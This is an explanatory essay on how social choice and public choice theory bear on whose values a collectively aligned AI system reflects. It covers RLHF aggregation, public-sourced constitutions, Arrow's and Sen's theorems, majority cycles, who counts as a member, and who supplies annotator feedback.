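# Whose values a collectively chosen AI reflects: results from social choice and public choice theory

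## How a group comes to choose an AI's values

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act on the goals or values that people want it to act on. Much of that work is technical and leaves open which people those are. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, ranks the question of "what—or whose—values" a system should follow first among the new questions that AI raises. Suppose a company tells a country's citizens that its chatbot is aligned with them. The citizens disagree about abortion, how blunt a machine should be, and whether it should discuss politics at all, but the model still has to respond in some way when somebody asks. Some process has turned their disagreements into a single pattern of behaviour, which may differ from what most of them want.

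Two bodies of theory deal with that conversion. Social choice theory studies how many people's separate answers combine into one. Public choice theory studies the incentives of the people who take part in or run a collective decision. Here, the members are the people whose values the AI is supposed to reflect, whether or not anyone asked them, and the developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides what goes into it. Without a collective process, the developer chooses the AI's values itself. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a summary of an experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledges that a small number of developers primarily set the values of AI models and that the public has had little opportunity to weigh in.

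### Aligned with the operator or with society

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that an AI "is aligned". A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the paper's term for whoever creates, runs and controls it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and are not compensated for them.

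Their running example is a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model succeeds but also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on as before, the same software is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

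Even a well-meaning operator needs some way to learn the members' preferences. Korinek and Balwit grant that a perfect altruist who carried out society's preferences would solve the problem, but they add that he becomes a dictator as soon as he misreads those preferences or fails to notice that they have changed. A well-meaning developer that guesses what the public wants is in the same position.

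"Society" also needs a definition. On Korinek and Balwit's account, a corporation's AI is socially aligned at the level of the corporation if it serves the shared interest of the corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers, even while taking market share from a rival. They distinguish that level from the level of a country and of the world, and they expect less agreement in larger groups. For this reason they do not require an AI to follow a complete social ranking of all options. Drawing on Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the limits of voting rules, they note that no such ranking is generally available. They instead use a partial ordering, in which society clearly ranks some pairs of options and leaves other pairs unranked. An AI violates social alignment when it goes against a ranking on which society generally agrees. Where society is split, as it is on contested political questions,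 the definition does not specify what the AI should do, and resolving the conflict becomes a task for governance.

### Three routes from the members to the model

**Comparisons by annotators.** *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the main way leading AI companies made their models more controllable and aligned them with human values. RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to produce text. The model generates two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person paid or invited to judge responses, picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, typically a second neural network, which scores responses so that the scores match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The developer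 then trains the language model, by trial and error, to produce responses that score highly. In some of the many variants, annotators rank or score a group of responses. Another variant, Direct Preference Optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

Annotators in this process compare pieces of text rather than vote on policies. One might prefer a balanced answer about gun control to an opinionated one, for example, and training turns thousands of such judgements into a general tendency. RLHF assumes that one true reward function lies behind all the choices, so it treats differences between annotators as noise. This is harmless when annotators make mistakes about which of two summaries is more accurate. It is a stronger assumption when they want different things, because fitting one function to all of them then combines their preferences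 by what is in effect an undeclared voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues call this form of aggregation "rather intransparent or flawed".

**Written principles.** A developer can instead write down how the model should behave and train it to comply. In constitutional AI, this document is a list of principles called a constitution. The model revises its own responses to fit principles drawn from the list, and a second model then compares pairs of responses against those principles. These comparisons are used to train a reward model, much as annotators' judgments would be. People therefore contribute by drafting the principles rather than judging responses, so whose values enter depends on who does the drafting. The team that introduced the method acknowledged that it had put its constitution together in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

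Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used statements from the public to write a constitution for a chatbot. They asked 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant. From the remaining 275, they kept those that drew the most agreement across the opinion groups in the data. They then trained one model on the resulting text and another on Anthropic's own constitution. As far as they know, no one had previously fine-tuned a language model on collectively sourced principles.

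The participants' votes did not settle everything. The researchers wrote the statements that the first participants saw, and they fixed the length of the public constitution at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a constitution cannot give a model any means of reporting. That reason is fair, but the decision was still the researchers'. Huang and colleagues list the subjective decisions they made so that others can make them differently.

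Annotator comparisons and written principles can also inform each other. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of a series of prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI used the rankings to check the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, rather than to train a model directly. It compared them with the rankings a reasoning model produced when told to apply the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, the researchers and an automated procedure drafted changes to the Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The team never took the final proposals back to the participants, so it is unknown whether the new wording captures what they meant. OpenAI also says that a change is less likely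 to be adopted the higher it would sit in the Spec's hierarchy of rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company continues to invest.

**Law and political pressure.** Members can also influence the developer from outside. Legislators can ban a use of AI, set minimum standards, tax a harmful activity or give injured people the right to sue. Even without a law, employees, customers and shareholders can press a company to drop a behaviour they find unethical. Korinek and Balwit add that such norms can also apply to the AI system itself. They give the example of lending, where bias was hard to establish when individual loan officers made the decisions, but a regulator can examine an algorithm.

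People whom no survey reaches can still influence an AI's values by voting, but their influence is imprecise. A voter who cares how chatbots answer political questions has to choose a candidate who also stands for many other things, and the developer then interprets whatever law results. Korinek and Balwit offer fairly thin evidence that informal pressure works. They point out that many AI companies have written codes of ethics or hired ethics teams, which shows that the companies felt the pressure but is weaker evidence that their models changed.

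### How answers combine, and who has reason to give them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field as the study of collective decision procedures, particularly how they turn individual inputs such as votes, preferences or judgements into collective outputs. The field's basic object is the aggregation rule, a procedure that takes everyone's answers and returns one result. Majority rule is an example, and so is a dictatorship, which returns one fixed person's answer whatever the others say. Social choice theorists write down properties a good rule should have and prove which rules, if any, have them.

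The choice of voting rule can greatly affect the result even when everybody answers honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods, applied to identical ballots, each put a different option first. A developer that reports "we asked the public and this is what they want" has therefore left out how the rule it used to combine the answers affected the result.

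Public choice theory studies how political actors use information and respond to incentives, according to Michael Munger's essay for Econlib, an online economics library. Its founders objected to the assumption that people are self-interested in markets but selfless in politics. One founder, James Buchanan, called the alternative "politics without romance", a phrase William Shughart uses in his Econlib encyclopedia entry. Munger's account allows for mixed motives in every setting, and officials and company staff may well have public purposes. He attributes differences in behaviour to the rules and rewards of each setting.

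The values a group chooses for an AI depend partly on who takes part. A citizen who spends an evening on a chatbot's draft constitution has almost no chance of changing it, while a firm whose product depends on one clause has good reason to send a lawyer year after year. Such interests are also few enough to know one another and bargain, which is harder for ordinary people, who are many, busy and scattered. Over time, a process meant to serve the group's members may come to serve the organised few, which public choice theorists call capture.

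Russell's essay *Who Decides and How* contrasts research on voting rules with research on incentives. Research on voting rules assumes that people take part and, usually, that the rule combines their true preferences. Research on incentives makes neither assumption and examines how self-interested people behave as voters, candidates or officials. The two overlap in the study of strategic voting, where someone misreports a preference because the rule rewards it. The terminology also overlaps. Russell calls both lines of research "public choice", and Shughart's Econlib entry counts Arrow, the central figure of modern social choice theory, among the founders of public choice.

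Russell acknowledges that public choice theory has trouble explaining why people vote. If they weighed only the expected gain from their own ballot, hardly anyone would vote in a large election. He warns against redesigning institutions based on predictions that merely sound right. The same caution applies to consultations about AI. Huang and colleagues, for instance, recruited their sample through a survey company rather than relying on volunteers, which reduces the advantage of those keenest to take part but doesn't change the incentives of those who run the exercise. When OpenAI reviewed its proposed changes, it weighed the participants' preferences alongside its safety policy, practical limits on deployment and product changes already under way. Any company would have to do something similar, and no aggregation rule describes that step.

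### One hundred members and three behaviours

A small invented example shows how a group's preferences get into a model. One hundred members must decide what an AI should do when a user asks it a contested political question. The AI can give its own view (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). The members fall into two camps, and the table gives their preference profile, a list of every member's ranking of the options.

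| | 60 members | 40 members |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: gives its own view | B: sets out both sides |
| Second choice | B: sets out both sides | C: declines |
| Third choice | C: declines | A: gives its own view |

The numbers are made up, but developers do face these options. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among OpenAI's rules, and these come close to B. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles tended to respond to contentious prompts by reframing the matter positively instead of refusing, which moves away from C. Political content was one of the areas where the participants in OpenAI's study departed most from the Spec.

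If the members vote on two options at a time, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, because the sixty prefer A to either one and the forty rank A last. An option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes, as A does here, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who advocated this way of voting in 1785.

Korinek and Balwit's test gives a less definite answer for the same hundred people. All of them rank B above C, so an AI that declines when it could have set out both sides goes against a preference the whole group shares. No other preference is unanimous, or nearly so. The AI could therefore either give its own view or set out both sides and still count as socially aligned, even though sixty members want it to give its own view and forty like that option least.

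## Setting the standard: what it means to reflect the members

Whether a model reflects the hundred members in the last example depends on what "reflects" means. Four standards are common, and they do not all lead to the same behaviour.

Following majorities selects A, in which the AI gives its own view. Maximising average welfare takes account of how much each member cares, which rankings leave out. Suppose the members rate each option from 0 to 10. The sixty give 10 to A, 7 to B (presenting both sides) and 0 to C (declining to answer), while the forty give 0 to A, 10 to B and 6 to C. B then averages 8.2, against 6.0 for A and 2.4 for C. Protecting the worst-off also favours B, because nobody rates it below 7, while some members rate A at 0 and others rate C at 0. Representing groups in proportion would mean something like giving an opinion in 60% of conversations and both sides in 40%.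 Conitzer and colleagues see a case for varying the response to a controversial question, since any one answer leaves out considerations on one side. They also mention voting rules that pick several responses at once, which the model could list as bullet points.

Different ratings can reverse these results without changing anyone's ranking. If the sixty had rated B only 2, and the forty had rated A 8 and C 9, A would average 9.2 and B 5.2, and A would also be better for the worst-off. Ballots that record only rankings would be identical in both cases.

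Protecting the worst-off can also require facts about the members' circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of taking a little money from rich Peter and giving it to poor Paul, which Paul likes and Peter does not. If their fortunes were swapped, Paul would still like the same transfer and Peter still would not. A standard based only on who prefers what has to treat the two transfers alike, even though the first takes from the rich and the second from the poor.

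In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared several of these standards using people's real choices between chatbot responses. They described the responses by 15 features and estimated how much each of 2,387 annotators valued each feature, based on that person's own choices. They then calculated how well each annotator would fare under differently aligned models, on a scale where zero means no better than picking a response at random.

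Under the model with the highest average welfare, some annotators had welfare below zero, meaning a coin toss would have served them better. Some also fell below zero under a random dictatorship, which in effect answers each question as a randomly drawn annotator would and so gives each camp influence in proportion to its size. Setting a minimum welfare for every annotator removed the worst losses but lowered the average, and raising the minimum lowered it further. A small number of annotators accounted for this drop, because accommodating them substantially reduced the welfare of everyone else.

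The team does not claim that 15 features capture what people want. Their method also infers how strongly annotators prefer something from how consistently they choose it, so an annotator who cares a lot but chooses erratically will look almost indifferent.

### Majority cycles and how often they occur

Following majorities has the advantage of needing only rankings, but it does not always give an answer. Suppose the hundred members had divided differently:

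| | 34 members | 33 members | 33 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: gives its own view | B: sets out both sides | C: declines |
| Second choice | B: sets out both sides | C: declines | A: gives its own view |
| Third choice | C: declines | A: gives its own view | B: sets out both sides |

The last 33 might want the AI to stay out of politics but think that, if it does speak, an open opinion is more honest than a show of balance. Each member's ranking is coherent, yet A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet discovered. Whatever the AI does, about two thirds of the members would prefer one specific alternative.

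The order of voting then settles the outcome. If the members first choose between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the final winner, and starting with A against C makes it B. Other ways of breaking the deadlock also produce different winners. Three voting methods produced three different winners for Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, whose preferences also form a cycle, with majorities of 12 to 11, 13 to 10 and 15 to 8.

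A reward model cannot represent a cycle in majority preferences, because it gives each response a number, and no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores ranks every pair of responses as the majority does.

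Cycles are rare in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new voting method, reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The share was only 73.62% among 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, though some of the rest may have ended in ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) also treats sports results and rankings of cities as elections. Of the elections it covers, 86% had an outright Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that lost no head-to-head vote but tied at least one. Among the city rankings, only 37% had an outright winner. A plausible reason is that cities can be good or bad in many unrelated ways, while parties give voters a common way of ordering candidates.

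Theoretical estimates of how often there is no Condorcet winner depend on what one assumes about the voters. A standard assumption, known as IAC, is that every way of dividing the electorate among the possible rankings is equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives a 1 in 16 chance of no Condorcet winner with three options and a very large electorate, and a simulation of an equivalent case by Liu and colleagues gave about 6%. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) assumes instead that voters pick their rankings at random, and finds that cycles become much more likely when every head-to-head vote is nearly tied.

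Liu and colleagues' main result applies when at least three annotators each rank *n* responses to a prompt and each ranking is a random draw. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants, so the chance of avoiding cycles shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The result holds both when all rankings are equally likely and under the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and an annotator fills in a ranking from the top, choosing each response with a probability proportional to its weight among those that remain.

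*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) wrongly cites this as a result about growing numbers of annotators. Three annotators are enough for the result, which depends on the number of responses.

A cycle among responses need not include the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, *n*, grows, but far more slowly than the chance of having no cycles shrinks. With three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many responses make it about ten times smaller.

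The theorem assumes randomly drawn rankings, and real annotators' rankings are less random. The Luce version keeps the weights within fixed bounds, so even the worst response has some minimum chance of ranking above the best one. This assumption fits poorly when people compare a correct answer with gibberish, but better when they compare many similar responses to an opinion question. A model can generate any number of such similar responses, so the election figures are probably too reassuring when applied to model responses.

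### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might just be a bad rule. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the five properties he required of one, in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever rankings the members hold.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity, or weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
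- Non-dictatorship: no single member's strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule has all five properties. One way to prove this is to assume every property except non-dictatorship and show that power then narrows to one member. A set of members is decisive if the collective ranking follows them whenever they agree on a pair of options. All hundred members together are decisive by unanimity. If the 34 members who rank A, B, C and the 33 who rank B, C, A form a decisive set of 67, the collective ranking puts B above C because both groups do.

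Only the 34 prefer A to C. If A comes out above C, the 34 have prevailed on that pair against everyone else. Otherwise, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B must be above A. Only the 33 with the ranking B, C, A prefer B to A, so in that case they have prevailed against everyone else.

A set that prevails on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose the 34 prevailed on A over C, and that they rank A first, C second and B third, while the other 66 put C first and order A and B however they like. The collective ranking puts A above C because the 34 prevail on that pair, and C above B because everybody agrees on it. It must therefore put A above B, even if all 66 others prefer B. By independence, the position of C cannot affect how A and B are ranked, so the 34 always prevail on A over B. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. The decisive set of 67 has been reduced to one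 of 34 or 33, and repeating the argument reduces it further until a single member, a dictator, is decisive alone.

The argument uses the same rankings that produce a majority cycle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes recent proofs that make this link exact, first by D'Antoni for rankings without ties and then by Livson and Prokopenko in general. These proofs allow a rule to output cycles and show that any rule with the other properties will produce a cycle for some set of rankings.

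### Ways around the theorem

Each way around the theorem gives up one of Arrow's assumptions. One way is to drop unrestricted domain, since members' preferences may follow a pattern that rules out cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that every member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The 34 and the first 33 fit this pattern when the three behaviours are placed in the order declines, sets out both sides, gives its own view. The last 33 do not, because they like both ends better than the middle. Had they ranked C, B, A instead, B would have beaten A by 66 to 34 and C by 67 to 33.

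Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when the number of voters is odd, single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle and the median voter's favourite option wins. With an even number, ties can spoil the ranking, but adding one fixed ballot repairs it. Discussion sometimes helps make preferences single-peaked, according to work by List and colleagues that the encyclopedia cites. But members must judge all the options on one common scale. Chatbot responses differ in length, tone, accuracy and politics, and people who agree on how to order them by tone may care more about something else.

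Another way out is to use how strongly members prefer one option to another. Arrow restricted his rules to rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, on which Wojtowicz and colleagues rely, gives a reason to add them anyway. Suppose that the members and the group all value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

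If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. Mixing two gambles averages each member's utility and must average the group's utility in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities does this.

The theorem does not fix the weights. Doubling one member's ratings and halving that member's weight leaves every decision unchanged, so "everyone counts equally" has no meaning until somebody makes the members' scales comparable. Arrow's worry therefore applies to the choice of weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the weights can also implement other standards. Guaranteeing each member a minimum, for example, gives the same result as maximising a weighted average in which the members who need protection count for more.

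Harsanyi's assumption about how a group values gambles is also open to dispute, because it leaves no room for fairness in the gamble itself. With the first set of ratings, a model that gives its own view 60% of the time and both sides 40% of the time averages 6.88, while one that always sets out both sides averages 8.2. No weighted sum can rate a mixture above the best option in it, so someone who thinks each camp is owed its share of the answers has to reject the assumption.

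The remaining possibility is to keep rankings and require less of the rule. Allan Gibbard examined rules that produce consistent strict preferences but not necessarily consistent ties. He found that every such rule with Arrow's other properties creates an oligarchy, a set of members who get their way when they agree and who each hold a veto. If the oligarchy includes everybody, the group has a strict preference only where nobody objects. This is close to Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment and shares its drawback of leaving most contested questions undecided.

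Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes. Borda scoring, which rates an option by the share of comparisons it wins, is one such rule. There is a good case that independence is too strong a requirement anyway. Gerry Mackie points to the American presidential election of 2000, in which independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Nader was on the ballot and was a relevant candidate. Iain McLean defends the condition on the grounds that rules without it are easy to manipulate, a connection that also appears in proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting. Even so, giving up independence seems less harmful than giving up any of the other four properties.

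### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen found a different conflict in 1970, between unanimity and individual rights. Suppose Ann and Bob share an AI assistant that can tell crude jokes to Ann only, to Bob only, or to neither. Ann dislikes such jokes and would prefer that nobody hear them, but she would rather hear them herself than let them coarsen Bob. From best to worst, her ranking is neither, Ann only, Bob only. Bob enjoys the jokes but thinks Ann needs them more, so his ranking is Ann only, Bob only, neither.

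Suppose each of them has the right to decide what they themselves hear. Ann's right rules out "Ann only", since she prefers "neither". Bob's right rules out "neither", since he prefers "Bob only". Both prefer "Ann only" to "Bob only", so unanimity rules out "Bob only", the last remaining option. Sen proved that no rule that handles every set of preferences can both respect unanimity and give even two people one protected choice each. The proof doesn't require independence or a collective ranking, so the usual ways of avoiding Arrow's result do not help.

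The conflict arises because Ann and Bob have preferences about each other's private business. If each sets their own assistant, the result is "Bob only", which both like less than "Ann only". Many people would accept that result and conclude that unanimous wishes should not count for much when they consist of meddling.

### Do the theorems rule out alignment through RLHF?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that Arrow's and Sen's theorems set a hard limit on RLHF. He assumes that the annotators are representative of the users, so the limit does not come from an unrepresentative sample. Each annotator ranks the model's responses, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Arrow's theorem implies that a rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and always yields a consistent ranking must follow a single annotator's ranking. Sen's theorem implies that a democratic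 method cannot protect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator. Mishra concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", and that developers should publish the voting rules they use and build models for narrower groups.

Arrow's theorem would make one annotator a dictator only if training satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives, and there is little reason to think it does. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites work showing that RLHF implicitly follows Borda scoring, which violates that condition. In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3; another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. These rankings form a majority cycle. Counting first choices selects response 2, while eliminating the least popular response and transferring its votes selects response 1. The example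 is a good argument for publishing the voting rule, but it does not show that every rule is unacceptable.

Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem, as printed, does not produce a contradiction. Annotator A ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra says that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that a contradiction follows. But the order 2, 3, 1 meets both requirements, and it also respects the only preference the two annotators share, for 3 over 1. The theorem is sound, and the example of Ann and Bob shows that it can apply to an AI system. It establishes that protecting private choices will sometimes override a unanimous wish, which is a much smaller loss than Mishra's conclusion suggests.

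Dai and Fleisig raise a more general difficulty with applying the theorems to RLHF. In the standard theory, a fixed set of voters ranks a short, fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, the possible prompts and responses are endless, each annotator compares only a few, and the annotators may not resemble the population. The reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig conclude that the established results need adjusting, and that some conditions, such as electing whatever a majority ranks first, have no clear counterpart in RLHF. They also call it naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input cannot work, because which properties matter depends on the decision.

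The theorem still applies to RLHF despite these differences. A reward model that can score any response can score three responses to the same prompt, and if the members' majority preferences among those three form a cycle, the scores must go against some majority. Collecting only a few comparisons from each person may hide the cycle without removing it. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) studies rules that use only a sample of people and issues, and still finds impossibility results.

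Adapting the conditions can also change what they require. Dai and Fleisig adapt the rule that a Condorcet winner should win, and they say their version captures the idea of majority preference. But it compares two responses by the average difference in how much people value them, so it is the average-welfare standard. With the first set of ratings for the hundred members, the sixty prefer A to B by 3 points and the forty prefer B to A by 10. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but the average favours B by 2.2 points.

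Mishra's proposal for narrower models suits some questions better than others. Dai and Fleisig separate preferences that a developer can tailor to each user from judgements that must affect all users. A taste for crude jokes is of the first kind. But if members disagree about how a model should discuss a conspiracy theory, giving each member the answer they prefer would give believers a model that agrees with them, without giving the people affected by those beliefs a say.

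## Deciding who counts and who is asked

The examples so far started with a given group of a hundred members. A developer has to decide who the members are and which of them to ask. Four populations are easy to confuse. The affected are all the people whose lives the AI changes, including those who never use it. The users are the people who talk to it. The members are the people whose values it is meant to reflect. The respondents are the people whose answers the developer collects, whether they judge responses as annotators or vote on written principles.

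A company might promise a chatbot that reflects the people of one country, sell it in thirty others and train it on the judgements of a few dozen contractors. Which of these groups is counted can change the result. Suppose the hundred members are the AI's users, of whom sixty want it to give its own view on contested questions (A) and forty want it to set out both sides (B). Suppose also that fifty people who never use the AI, but live and vote among those who do, all prefer B. Counting them as well turns a 60 to 40 majority for A into a 90 to 60 majority for B without anyone changing their mind.

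*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving slower saves energy and reduces pollution for everyone else. One study it cites found that a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile could vary by 13% depending on its programming, which is a large difference across a global fleet. A car that learns how to drive from its occupants takes account of them but not of the other people its driving affects.

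### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

Social choice theory takes the electorate as given, because it starts from a preference profile, which is the set of rankings held by particular people. Arrow's theorem applies equally to users, citizens or everyone affected, so it offers no reason to choose one of these groups over the others.

Baum divides the design of a socially chosen AI into three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He argues that designers must make all three at the outset, because any process for deciding who has standing needs participants of its own. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. An AI told to work out for itself who should count would likewise have to learn the answer from somebody.

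This applies even to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people could think as well as the AI does. Yudkowsky specifies humankind as the group whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so he decides who has standing before the AI begins. For example, if most people would rather remain human, the existence of technologically enhanced "posthumans" could depend on whether the designers gave them standing.

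Despite the regress, some starting points are less arbitrary than others. If users, citizens and everyone affected would each vote for the same list of members, it doesn't matter which group votes first. The regress becomes a problem when one group gains by leaving another out, as the car's occupants do.

Some candidates for standing cannot easily take part. About a quarter of the world's people were under 15 when Baum wrote, and although parents look after many of their children's interests, the young differ from their elders on questions such as gay rights. Future people cannot answer a survey, so the developer must choose someone to answer for them. Farm robots that learned only from farm managers could treat livestock worse than human farmhands do. AIs might one day have a claim to standing too, but if they were counted, anyone who could copy them could outvote everyone else.

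If no one defines whose values count, the AI reflects whoever turns up. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and by talking to it repeatedly, a small group taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. A fixed definition of the group also has a weakness, because people who want to influence the AI can try to change who belongs to the group. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of later work Baum did there, lists fertility policy and genocide among the extreme ways of doing this.

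Baum concludes that social choice can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. He adds that decisions about standing may matter more than whether a developer uses social choice, since a designer who programs in a fixed moral theory also has to decide whether animals or future people count. Both approaches do require decisions about standing, but social choice leaves a good deal more open after that. Once a developer has chosen the group's members, it can let them decide how blunt a chatbot should be, whereas a designer who programs in a fixed theory makes that decision for them.

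### Who has supplied the feedback

In practice, the first respondents were small groups of contractors. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of language models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI used 40 contractors. About 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. OpenAI had screened them partly for how well their judgements matched its researchers', so even a much larger pool chosen this way would have leaned towards the researchers' views. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that it had aligned the model with a specific group's preferences and not with human values in general.

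The annotators for Anthropic's 2022 work all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. The researchers did not screen them for agreement, hoping that varied judgements would help.

Two later research datasets drew on many more people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the platform Prolific to hold conversations with 21 language models and rate the responses. They opened separate studies in 33 countries so that the platform's most active countries would not dominate, and they added samples from the United Kingdom and the United States matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, with 3,603 annotators in five countries, and compared it with PRISM and Anthropic's published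 data.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 40 | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where from | Mostly Southeast Asia and the US | US | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons not in English | Unpublished | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Answers traceable to individual annotators | Unpublished | No | Yes | Yes |

These numbers can make the samples seem more representative than they are. PRISM's participants all spoke English and, despite the quotas, leaned White, Western and educated. Its two census-matched samples were also somewhat skewed, and Kirk and colleagues could only partly correct this. Meta balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but it hired everyone through a data-labelling platform, which favours people who already work online.

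Balancing participants by country also does little to balance their views. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among chatbot responses that leaned towards either traditional or secular values, and towards either economic and physical security or individual self-expression. Average preferences were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations. A developer could therefore fill a quota of Brazilians or Italians and still miss most of the disagreement within either country.

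It is unclear how far any of this applies to the models people use. Chalkidis found that companies disclosed little or nothing about the annotators for their later models. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without saying how many people made them or who those people were. OpenAI gave no information about its annotators from GPT-4 onwards. Developers also increasingly rely on model-generated judgements and responses, which makes the human respondents harder to identify. The public datasets show that broader recruitment is possible, but they are not evidence that developers recruit this way.

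Even a developer that tries to recruit broadly will reach some people much more easily than others. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams that OpenAI chose to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide, partly because the platforms they used did not reach the people they wanted.

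Even when people took part, their views could be hard to record. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, ran discussion groups online and in person, but the conversations were hard to transcribe because speech-recognition tools performed poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Another team built a platform that paid African artists and designers for contributing. Payment can bring in people who could not otherwise spare the time, but people and organisations with a stake in the outcome will still have more reason to take part than others.

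OpenAI gives no figures for how much more optimistic the online recruits were. Their optimism is still worrying because it bears directly on the questions the teams were asking. A sample with too many AI enthusiasts could approve chatbot behaviour that the wider public would reject.

### How well a sample stands in for the members

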